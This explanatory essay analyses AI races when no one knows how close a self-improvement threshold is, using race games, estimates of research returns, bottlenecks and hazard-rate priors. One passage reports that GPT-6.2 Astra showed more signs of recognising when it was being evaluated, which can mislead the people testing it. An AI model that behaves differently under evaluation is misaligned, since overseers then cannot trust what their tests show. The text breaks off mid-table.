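# AI races when no one knows how close runaway self-improvement is

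## The race, the threshold and the four things racers do not know

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states each try to build advanced artificial intelligence before the others do. These companies and states are *racers*, and the *frontier* is the capability of the most advanced one. Racers compete for ordinary reasons, such as customers, investment and military strength, but also because AI systems can help to build AI systems. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The *self-improvement threshold* is the capability level beyond which progress would speed up without further human effort. Nobody knows where this threshold is, and it may not exist.

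### Good's argument and the value of being first

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the original argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which was published the next year (Good, 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wanted it to happen soon, and opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. But he added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

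Good's argument does not settle how much better each new machine would be, or how long it would take to build. Suppose each generation of AI needs six months to build the next. If the gains halve each time, from 40 percent to 20 to 10 and so on, capability roughly doubles in total and then stalls. If every gain is 40 percent, capability keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. Progress speeds up only if the gains get larger or the six months get shorter, and only then has AI passed the threshold. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range, including cases where AI merely multiplies the speed of progress and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out, so the term alone does not imply an explosion.

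Crossing the threshold first can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two developers are on the same path, three months apart, and each advances one step a month, so the leader is three steps ahead. The leader then crosses the threshold and starts to advance ten steps a month. When the follower reaches the threshold three months later, the leader is thirty steps ahead, although the lead in calendar time is still three months. Ord gives this widening of the gap as one reason to expect a winner-take-all contest.

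Whether the lead would last depends on what the leader could do with it before the follower caught up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects the arguments on both sides. Some analysts worry that an AI far beyond human ability could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defence possible, and so neutralise the rival's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could work even against a superintelligence. Others expect spies to carry the leader's secrets to its rivals before the lead gives the leader much advantage. Even brilliant ideas also have to go through procurement and production, which are slow.

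These doubts are serious, but a race requires only that the racers believe a lead would last. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

The leading developers say they have started on the process. In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, making it the first model at that level that the company has released externally (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist. OpenAI and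 its rival Anthropic have both said that pacing development would make sense, but they still compete hard for business customers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### Four unknowns

"We don't know how close it is" runs together four kinds of ignorance.

First, a self-improvement threshold may not exist. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) tries to quantify the possibility by fitting a mathematical model of AI research to data on recent progress and varying the uncertain inputs at random. In 49 percent of the simulations, software progress could sustain itself with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers.

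In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Salvaggio (2026) doubts that skill at coding will carry over to the rest of research. He points to an experiment in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers. The agents handled the engineering, but they failed to use feedback or to abandon approaches that were not working. The experiment is good evidence of what those agents lacked, but weaker evidence that no threshold exists, since a later system might have those abilities.

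A racer that is sure the threshold exists still has to work out at what capability it lies, and the answer may differ between racers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research as becoming self-amplifying when the research system as a whole crosses a stability boundary, rather than when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence. If that is right, the same AI could be below the threshold at one company and past it at another with more chips or better-organised experiments.

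Racers are also unsure of their own position. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the field has no agreed measure of AI research automation, the share of AI research and development that AI systems do. The available measurements conflict. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that company data on real work lag well behind forecasts based on benchmarks. Tests can also mislead the people who run them. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did.

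Rivals' positions are even harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. Developers also have reasons to keep quiet, and Perrigo (2026) describes the race as secretive in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI*. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence might help other companies develop similar techniques.

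A hypothetical example shows why the four unknowns need separate treatment. On a scale of capability, the threshold is at 70, a developer is at 60 and its only rival is at 40. If the developer knows all this, its choice is easy. It can advance to 65, stop there, spend a year on safety and still be ahead. The cases that follow each hide one fact from the developer.

- If the developer does not know whether there is a threshold, it has to decide how much to stake on reaching one, when the same money could go into ordinary products.
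- If it knows that there is a threshold but not that it lies at 70, it has to decide how large a step to take before it stops to check. Small steps suddenly look attractive.
- If it does not know that it stands at 60 itself, its best purchase is probably a better measurement, before it either speeds up or slows down.
- If it does not know that the rival is at 40, it cannot tell whether a year's pause would cost it the lead. It might look for intelligence about the rival, or propose that each side let the other inspect its work.

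Good information about one of these reveals little about the others. A developer could measure its own systems perfectly and still not know whether 70 was the right threshold.

### Race models, equilibrium and odds

Economists and game theorists study such choices with a *race model*, a simplified mathematical description of the contest. It specifies the players, each player's options, the prize for winning and the risk that rushing causes a disaster. The *finish line* is the point at which a player wins the prize. In some models it is the self-improvement threshold, and in others it is a finished product.

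A toy version of the race has two developers, each of which either sprints or holds back, and a prize worth 100. If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning safely, so each can expect 50. Sprinting subtracts 15 from a developer's payoff, and if one or both sprint, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster in which neither gets the prize. A developer that sprints alone is certain to win if there is no disaster, so it can expect 70 minus 15, or 55, and the other gets nothing. If both sprint, each has an even chance of winning if there is no disaster, so each can expect 35 minus 15, or 20.

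Sprinting is then the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 55 instead of 50 if the rival holds back, and 20 instead of 0 if the rival sprints. Both therefore sprint, although both would prefer the 50 they would get if both held back. Both sprinting is an *equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The term does not imply that the outcome is good or calm.

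Now suppose both developers believe that there is only an even chance that a threshold exists, and that without one a sprint would cost the sprinter money and change nothing else. Sprinting alone is now worth 45 on average (half of 70, plus half of 50, minus 15), which is less than the 50 from holding back together, so mutual restraint has become an equilibrium. Unfortunately, mutual sprinting is also an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to sprint still does slightly better by sprinting too (27.5) than by holding back (25).

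*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between a leading state and a lagging one, with similar results. Certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, while moderate doubt widens the range of conditions in which a pause is rational, because neither side is sure that anyone can win. This result concerns doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and doubt about a rival's position may not have the same effect.

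A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes what someone believes before new evidence arrives. The developer at 60 might think the threshold is equally likely to lie at any whole number from 61 to 100. The *hazard rate*, written λ, is the chance that an event happens in the next small step, given that it has not happened yet. With that prior, the chance of crossing the threshold on the step to 61 is one in forty, or 2.5 percent. If the developer reaches 80 without crossing the threshold, twenty candidates remain and the chance on the next step is 5 percent. At 90 it is 10 percent. The chance rises even though the threshold is fixed, because each step without a crossing rules out one place where it could have been.

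The problem with that calculation is that it takes the prior for granted. Economists distinguish *risk*, where people can state the odds, from *ambiguity*, where nobody can. The standard illustration uses two urns of red and black balls. One holds fifty of each colour, and the other holds an unknown mixture. A bet on red involves risk with the first urn and ambiguity with the second, and many people avoid the second urn whichever colour they have to bet on.

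The self-improvement threshold is much more like the second urn. A colleague of the developer at 60 could spread the same even odds over every number up to 1,000, and the hazard on the next step would drop from 2.5 percent to about 0.1 percent. Neither has a record of past thresholds to show which prior is better. The 49 percent from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is the share of draws within one author's equations and input ranges. Other equations would give another share, so it isn't a known chance. A racer that faces risk can choose whatever does best on average. Under ambiguity it has no single average, and it may do better with a choice that turns out tolerably under every prior it finds credible.

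### Two ways to be wrong

A racer can act as if the threshold were nearer or farther away than it is.

A racer that thinks the threshold is closer than it is spends heavily and cuts corners on safety for a prize that does not arrive. It may also create the competition it feared. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking a race. A racer that notices its error can stop overspending, but a rival that sped up in response may not stop as readily, and an unsafe system can do damage well short of any threshold.

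Failing to notice that the threshold is near is a less visible mistake, but it could be much harder to correct. The racer keeps the safeguards and pace of review that suited slower progress, and its systems become too capable for them. Ord notes that recursive self-improvement could make each release a larger jump in capability, which would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

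Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that AI is somewhat less likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He calls a plan bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it assumes the crucial events will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

Watching progress closely helps less than one would hope. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which improvements arrive at random and accelerate until they explode. Even an observer who knows every parameter of that model can't predict the timing of the explosion precisely, because the uncertainty does not vanish as a fraction of the time left. For example, if a forecast of ten months could be out by half, a forecast of ten days might be too.

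In the same model, suppose the observer is unsure of the growth exponent, which governs how strongly progress feeds on itself, and it may be close to its critical value. The chance that the explosion is still to come then falls only in inverse proportion to the time waited, so doubling the wait halves the chance. This decline is so slow that the average waiting time is infinite, even though the explosion is certain to come eventually. The paper presents these results as mathematics, not as forecasts of AI. Still, a racer that plans around an "expected date" for the threshold should first check that its beliefs imply a finite one.

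## What sets the threshold, and why estimates of it disagree

Better AI can do more research, which produces better software, which in turn improves the AI. "Software" here covers everything except the chips, including a model's design, its training methods, its data and the tools around it. Every improvement adds research effort, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. The self-improvement threshold is the point where the added effort starts to more than make up for the added difficulty.

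### The condition under full automation

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, isolate this loop by assuming that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort per month doubles. A gain in capability counts as a doubling if it raises output as much as doubling the number of copies would.

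How quickly ideas get harder to find depends on the *returns to research*, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the effort ever spent) doubles. Efficiency grows as cumulative effort to the power r, so a developer has to multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/r) to double efficiency.

Suppose a developer has spent 100 units of effort and r is 0.8. Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2.38 for each doubling, so the first doubling takes 138 more units and the second takes another 328. But by then the developer has twice as many AI researchers, who get through 328 units in the time that 164 would have taken before. The second doubling therefore takes 164/138, or 1.19, times as long as the first, so progress is slowing.

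If r is 1.25, each doubling takes only 1.74 times as much work as the one before. The first takes 74 units and the second 129, but the workforce is twice as large for the second, so it finishes in the time that 64.5 units would have taken before. The second doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the first, which means progress is speeding up.

In general, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last but has twice as many researchers working on it, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. This factor is below 1 whenever r is greater than 1, which means each doubling is faster than the last.

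If the first doubling takes a month and r is 1.25, the next three take about 26, 23 and 20 days, and the model predicts infinite improvement in under eight months. Real software can't improve without limit, because r has to fall as it approaches physical limits. If r is 0.8 instead, the developer still gets six doublings, a 64-fold improvement, in the first ten months. After three months, it would have completed two doublings, compared with three when r is 1.25. With noisy measurements, a racer could easily mistake one case for the other.

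Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so the common objection that they are getting harder to find does not rule out an explosion. The blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who fit an economic model to AI research and conclude that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but at r = 1.25 progress still accelerates even though each doubling takes 74 percent more effort than the last. Progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice the effort of the one before.

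### Published estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe r for research that AI does alone, so the estimates come from human research. They compare how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Eth and Davidson collect several, mostly from the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision (training efficiency, 2012–2022) | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
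| Reinforcement learning (how much data it needs) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.1 |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logical formulas) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Computer vision is the most relevant of these because it uses the same deep-learning methods as today's leading systems. Epoch's 5th-to-95th-percentile range for it includes both cases worked through above. Epoch also had to use the number of authors publishing in the field as a stand-in for research effort. If many of the newcomers contributed little, true effort grew more slowly than the number of authors, and r is higher than 1.4.

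Eth and Davidson calculated the figure of 4 for algorithms in general themselves, and they advise treating it with especially great caution. They divide a median improvement of 28 percent a year by the roughly 7 percent annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, although few programmers do research on algorithms.

Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4. They reason that the efficiency data leave out improvements made after the main training run and gains that let AI do things it couldn't do before, and that accounting for either could plausibly double r. These judgements are reasonable, but the guess depends heavily on them, because the vision estimate alone leaves a real chance that r is below 1.

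The value of r at full automation matters more than its value today. Eth and Davidson think there is plenty of room for improvement above human level. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs already used close to 10^26 in early 2025. This suggests that AI training could still become much more efficient. They add that the sooner full automation arrives, the less likely r is to have fallen below 1 by then.

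### Partial automation and bottlenecks

In practice AI does only part of the research, so a gain in software efficiency raises research effort by less than it would under the full automation described above. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when software efficiency rises by 1 percent. With full automation, s is 1. Doubling efficiency multiplies research effort by 2^s, and progress speeds up when r × s is greater than 1.

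With r at 2, AI research becomes self-accelerating once s passes 0.5, which could happen well before full automation. With r at 1.25, s has to pass 0.8. With r at 0.8, even full automation is not enough. So r largely determines whether a software-only threshold exists, and a racer can use s to judge how far away it is.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) models s as depending mainly on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how good it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A bottleneck is strong when plenty of one kind of work cannot make up for a shortage of another.

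If AI does half of all research tasks at almost no cost, the whole budget can go to the other half. In Jones's equations, progress then becomes twice as fast with the strongest possible bottlenecks and four times as fast with a milder setting. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks, progress becomes 10 times as fast with the first setting and 100 times as fast with the second.

After that, further improvement at the tasks AI already does barely speeds up progress. In Jones's model, a 1 percent improvement in machines speeds up progress by a percentage equal to the machines' share of research spending, and that share shrinks as machines get better at a fixed set of tasks. A racer's AI can therefore become much more capable while s falls. AI raises s by taking over tasks that used to need people.

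Computing power is the bottleneck that analysts argue about most. Even if AI did all the thinking, testing its ideas would still require chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and that experiments used the rest. It also cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. In the paper's framework, an input's share of spending shows how strongly research effort responds to it. If the one-third share for researchers carried over to automated research, s would be about one third, and r would have to be above 3.

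Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could experiment at that scale. The effective supply of experiments would grow along with the supply of researchers, and s would move back towards 1. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

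This works only if experiments that use little computing power stay informative. Eth and Davidson concede that, if the frontier keeps moving to larger systems, useful experiments may have to grow too, which would cancel the savings. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how far researchers can substitute for experimental computing, and they call it inconclusive. The historical estimates of r don't help much here, because AI researchers had more computing power every year, and some of the progress credited to them may have come from the extra chips.

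Evidence also suggests that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with an equation in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithmic quality. With computing power at 100, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing. They also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have found improvements suited to large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might have looked for different improvements.

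Data could also run short. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) points out that AI can write large numbers of mathematics problems, keep those whose answers check out and train on them. Few other kinds of work are so easy to check. Only parts of AI research are, since a program can time a piece of code in seconds but the merit of a new model design may show only after an expensive training run.

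If AI speeds up the easily checked parts first, the result may be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training involves two processes that each take 50 units of resources. AI could reduce the first to almost nothing, which would cut the total from 100 to about 50. Progress might accelerate throughout that reduction, then stop because the second process still takes 50 units. A racer in the middle of a spurt could reasonably believe it had crossed the threshold for good.

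Finally, each round of self-improvement takes time, because developers must train, test and deploy a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the length of each round shrinks rapidly towards zero. He concludes that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, although growth can still be faster than exponential without it.

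### Why the threshold may differ between racers

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines the threshold by a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. This number is the potential boost to research from a gain in AI capability, multiplied by the fraction of that boost that survives the development process and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Gains grow from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

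Suppose the potential boost is 1.5 times the rate at which research gets harder. A developer that turns 80 percent of the boost into better systems has a reproduction number of 1.2. A rival that turns only 60 percent of it has a reproduction number of 0.9, either because it has too few chips to test its AI's ideas or because its staff take longer to review them. Review includes safety checks, so a developer that cuts those checks to move faster may also bring its own threshold closer.

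In the basic version of this model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number, unless a shortage of people or chips was wasting some of the boost. A large developer can therefore advance very quickly while still below the threshold, and a smaller one can pass it before any acceleration is visible. So a steep line on a benchmark chart is poor evidence of whether a developer has passed the threshold.

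The length of the development cycle limits how fast the gains can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, an initial gain grows by at most 44 percent a year, however much research the developer does during each cycle.

Racers also learn from each other, by reading published work, reusing software and hiring each other's staff. Suppose a gain of 10 at either of two companies leads to a further gain of 7 at the same company and 4 at its rival. Neither company is self-amplifying alone. But if both start with a gain of 10, each gains 11 in the next round. Together they are past the threshold, but neither would discover this by studying only its own research.

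Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the AI further. A company with strong sales could see its progress accelerate even if its software loop were too weak to cause this alone. A state that funds its programme through taxes would get less from this loop, at least until AI raised output across its whole economy.

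### Estimates of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure how close the industry is to the threshold. They assume that software efficiency, research staff and computing power all roughly triple each year, which makes r about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Each additional point on the index requires about 15 percent more software efficiency, so for the loop to sustain itself, each point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

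They estimate the actual return by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which makes r × s a little under 0.6.

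This is a useful first attempt, but its inputs are too uncertain to support a firm verdict. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. But the recent return can be higher than the average. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be 19 percent per point, above the requirement.

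The requirement could also change. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, r would be about 2.1 and the required return would fall to 7 percent, so even the 9 percent average would be enough. Another estimate is 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales, which would raise the requirement to 18 percent. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower r. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months.

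Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a multiple of only about 1.7, but replacing the Anthropic engineers' answers in their calculation with METR's survey results raises it to about 3.5 to 7, which overlaps with Naam's range. Much of the gap could therefore depend on how far one trusts people's reports of their own productivity.

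Naam also points to OpenAI's records of real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. The longest tasks at which they succeeded 80 percent of the time were about 15 minutes long, whereas the benchmark estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about four hours. Naam admits the two sets of tasks differ. His evidence is strong against the idea that AI could soon run research alone, but it has less bearing on s, because a system that needs frequent help can still make a researcher much faster.

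*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel, who doubts that AI's present weakness is a good guide to its future ability. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI research has plenty of easy discoveries left for a persistent system to find. If he is right, s could stay low for years and then rise within months.

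### Why new data may not settle the dispute

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss the automation of AI research. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that the participants often talked past each other because they had different views of how automation proceeds. The paper describes four such views.

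- In an explosion, AI takes over an ever larger share of the work, and the faster progress soon removes whatever bottlenecks remain.
- In a fizzle, AI takes over more and more of the work too, but the improvements it finds are too small to keep the process going.
- Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it back. AI writes the code and runs the experiments, and people still set the pace.
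- In an expanding pie, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if research moves very fast.

Early on, all four look much the same: AI does more of the work each year, and researchers get faster.

Toner and colleagues found that people on each side can reconcile their view with evidence that seems to contradict it. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a limit to the models' general intelligence. People who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a rapid catch-up once the tools improved. Similarly, rapid automation of research tasks may speed up the automation of everything else, or it may show only that the easy tasks went first and that progress is closer to stalling. Until a bottleneck appears, nobody can tell whether there is one ahead.

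*Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a post by an OpenAI employee, describes reactions to a METR study which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Some prominent members of the AI safety community said the findings made them physically ill. Sceptics pointed to the study's redactions and to Anthropic's spending on computing power, which was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

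Better-chosen evidence could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would give some indication of how much a shortage of computing power would limit progress, before the shortage occurs. The participants at the CSET workshop also wanted more data, though they had doubts about what it could settle. But full automation requires AI to choose research directions and lead whole projects, and Toner and colleagues warn that evidence of progress on those tasks may not appear until shortly before full automation.

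## From a guess about the threshold to the odds on the next step

A racer can't wait until everyone agrees where the threshold lies. Each time it plans a more capable system, it has to judge how likely that system is to cross the threshold, with only a prior to go on. It can calculate that probability from the prior with one division.

### The conversion

Let F(x) be the probability that the threshold lies at or below capability level x, and let f(x) be the density of the prior at x, meaning the probability per unit of capability there. A racer that has reached x without crossing can rule out every lower level, which leaves a probability of 1 − F(x). The hazard rate is the density as a share of what is left:

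λ(x) = f(x) ÷ (1 − F(x))

Much of this mathematics comes from environmental economics. *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (Liski and Salanié, 2019) uses the same definition for a planner who lets a stock such as greenhouse gases grow towards an unknown tipping point. To find the chance of crossing the threshold during a whole step, the racer divides the probability that the threshold lies within the step by the probability that it lies anywhere ahead. If those probabilities are 6 percent and 60 percent, the chance of crossing is 10 percent.

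Unlike probabilities, hazards can be added over successive steps. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month. Over a year, the hazard adds up to 0.12, but the probability of the event is about 11 percent, because the event can't happen in December if it has already happened in March. In general, a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H).

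### Three priors

An exponential prior with a mean of 10 has a density of 0.1 × e^(−x/10) at x and gives a probability of e^(−x/10) that the threshold lies beyond x. The density divided by that probability is 0.1 at every x, so each further unit has a 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent, chance of crossing the threshold. After safely covering 50 units, a racer with this prior still expects the threshold to be 10 units away.

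If the prior is uniform from 0 to 10, the chance that the next step crosses the threshold rises with every safe step, as it did with the even odds in the first section. The chance of crossing it in the next unit is 10 percent at level 0, 20 percent at level 5 and 50 percent at level 8. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) assumes a uniform prior for the temperature at which the climate tips, and in its model too, each degree safely passed makes the next one more dangerous.

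The log-uniform prior is for a racer that does not know even the threshold's order of magnitude. It makes the threshold equally likely to fall in any doubling. There are almost exactly ten doublings between 1 and 1,000, so a racer at level 1 has about a 10 percent chance of reaching the threshold in its next doubling. If it gets to level 10 without reaching the threshold, 6.6 doublings are left and the chance is 15 percent, and at level 100 it is 30 percent.

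The same prior looks much less alarming when progress is counted in single units. The step from 1 to 2 has a 10 percent chance of crossing the threshold, the step from 10 to 11 has a 2 percent chance, and the step from 100 to 101 has a 0.4 percent chance. The chance per unit keeps falling until about level 370, then rises. Doublings are probably the better unit for AI, because computing power and software efficiency tend to grow by multiples, but a racer that switches between the two units without noticing could convince itself that the risk is either high or low.

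Two racers can agree on the average and still disagree about the next step. Suppose one has the exponential prior and the other has a uniform prior from 0 to 20. Both expect the threshold at 10. If each accepts at most an 8 percent chance of crossing per unit, the first never leaves level 0, while the second advances to level 8. If the limit is 12 percent, the first never stops, and the second stops at level 12. Neither has made a mistake, but they disagree about how widely the possibilities are spread around the average. A survey that asked each for its best guess would miss this disagreement.

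### What the absence of a takeoff shows

As a racer advances without crossing the threshold, the chance that the next step of a given size will cross it stays the same under the exponential prior and rises under the uniform one. Under other priors the chance can fall, especially if the racer doubts that a threshold exists.

Lemoine and Traeger point out that probability placed on thresholds that will never be reached can represent the chance that there is no tipping point. Their base-case prior allows for a threshold as high as 4.27°C of warming, but the best policy in a world without tipping points would never let warming pass 3.33°C. The part of the prior above 3.33°C, about 27 percent, therefore amounts to a belief that no relevant threshold exists.

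As a racer advances, the chance of crossing the threshold on the next step can rise even as the racer becomes less confident that a threshold exists. Suppose a racer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that no threshold exists, and otherwise uses the uniform prior from 0 to 10. The first unit of progress has a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold. If the racer reaches level 8 without crossing it, the racer's belief that a threshold exists has fallen from 50 to 17 percent, but the chance of crossing it in the next unit has risen to 8.3 percent. With the exponential prior and the same initial doubt, the chance falls from 4.8 percent at level 0 to 2.6 percent at level 10 and 1.1 percent at level 20.

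How much reassurance a racer should take from the lack of a crossing so far also depends on how likely it had thought one would be by now. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) addresses a related question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), treating each year of research since 1956 as a trial that might have produced it. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula, puts the chance of success in the next year at 1 in 66 after 64 failures. But the rule also implies a 50 percent chance in the first year, which Davidson rejects as far too high. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, his preferred update rule lowers the annual chance only to 1 in 364 after the same 64 failures. The failures are weak evidence because someone who started at 1 in 300 would have expected most of them.

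All these calculations assume that a crossing shows immediately. But the reproduction-number model in the previous section implies that a developer can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible, so the absence of a takeoff does not prove that the threshold is still ahead. Liski and Salanié build such delays into their model. Suppose a racer with the uniform prior jumps straight from level 0 to level 5 and then pauses. The probability that it has crossed is 50 percent. If a crossing has a 20 percent chance of becoming visible each month, that probability falls to 34 percent after three months with no visible acceleration, 21 percent after six and 6 percent after twelve.

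The delay therefore makes a pause informative. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) models a manager who runs down a natural resource when tipping is immediate, and who learns nothing new about the threshold until reserves reach a new record low. The information from a pause is useful to an AI developer only if the developer is watching for the right signs.

A racer might also conclude that it has probably crossed the threshold already. In Guillouet and Martimort's *Acting in the Darkness* (2024), this belief weakens the case for caution, because nothing the decision-maker does after the tipping point can lower the rate at which a catastrophe arrives. Liski and Salanié reach a different conclusion because their planner can still limit the damage. They compare the planner to a skater who hears the ice crack and can turn back while it holds. The skater is the better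 comparison for AI only as long as developers can still restrain or shut down what they have built, because otherwise caution comes too late.

### Deciding without a precise prior

A critic could fairly call a figure like 9.5 percent falsely precise. Inputs that Davidson found plausible gave a chance of AGI by 2036 of anywhere from 1 to 18 percent, and he expected other people to get different answers with the same method.

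One could reply, correctly, that racers can't avoid using odds. A developer that takes a step to gain 5 at the risk of losing 100 acts as though the chance of the loss were below 5 percent. But working out the odds a choice implies doesn't justify the choice.

Racers often don't need to settle on one prior. At level 5, the chance that the next unit crosses the threshold is 3.4 percent under the log-uniform prior, 9.5 percent under the exponential prior and 20 percent under the uniform prior from 0 to 10. A racer has to choose between these priors only if the step is worth taking at some of these figures but not at others.

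The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for those cases in 1989. The decision-maker keeps a set of priors, evaluates each option under the prior that is worst for it, and picks the option whose worst result is best. Hellmann and Thijssen explain in *Fear of the Market or Fear of the Competitor?* (2018) that a person can follow this rule with perfect consistency, so choosing without a single prior need not be irrational.

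The rule can favor caution or speed. The table shows two separate decisions for a racer at level 5. In the first, the racer can stand still and get nothing, or take a step that gains 15 but loses 100 if it crosses the threshold. In the second, its rival is about to take the step, and the racer loses 100 if the rival crosses alone. The racer can remove that danger by giving up 12 to keep pace.

| Prior | Chance of crossing | Expected result of taking the step | Expected result of letting the rival go ahead |
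|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 3.4% | +11.6 | −3.4 |
| Exponential | 9.5% | +5.5 | −9.5 |
| Uniform | 20% | −5 | −20 |
| Equal weight on all three | 11% | +4 | −11 |

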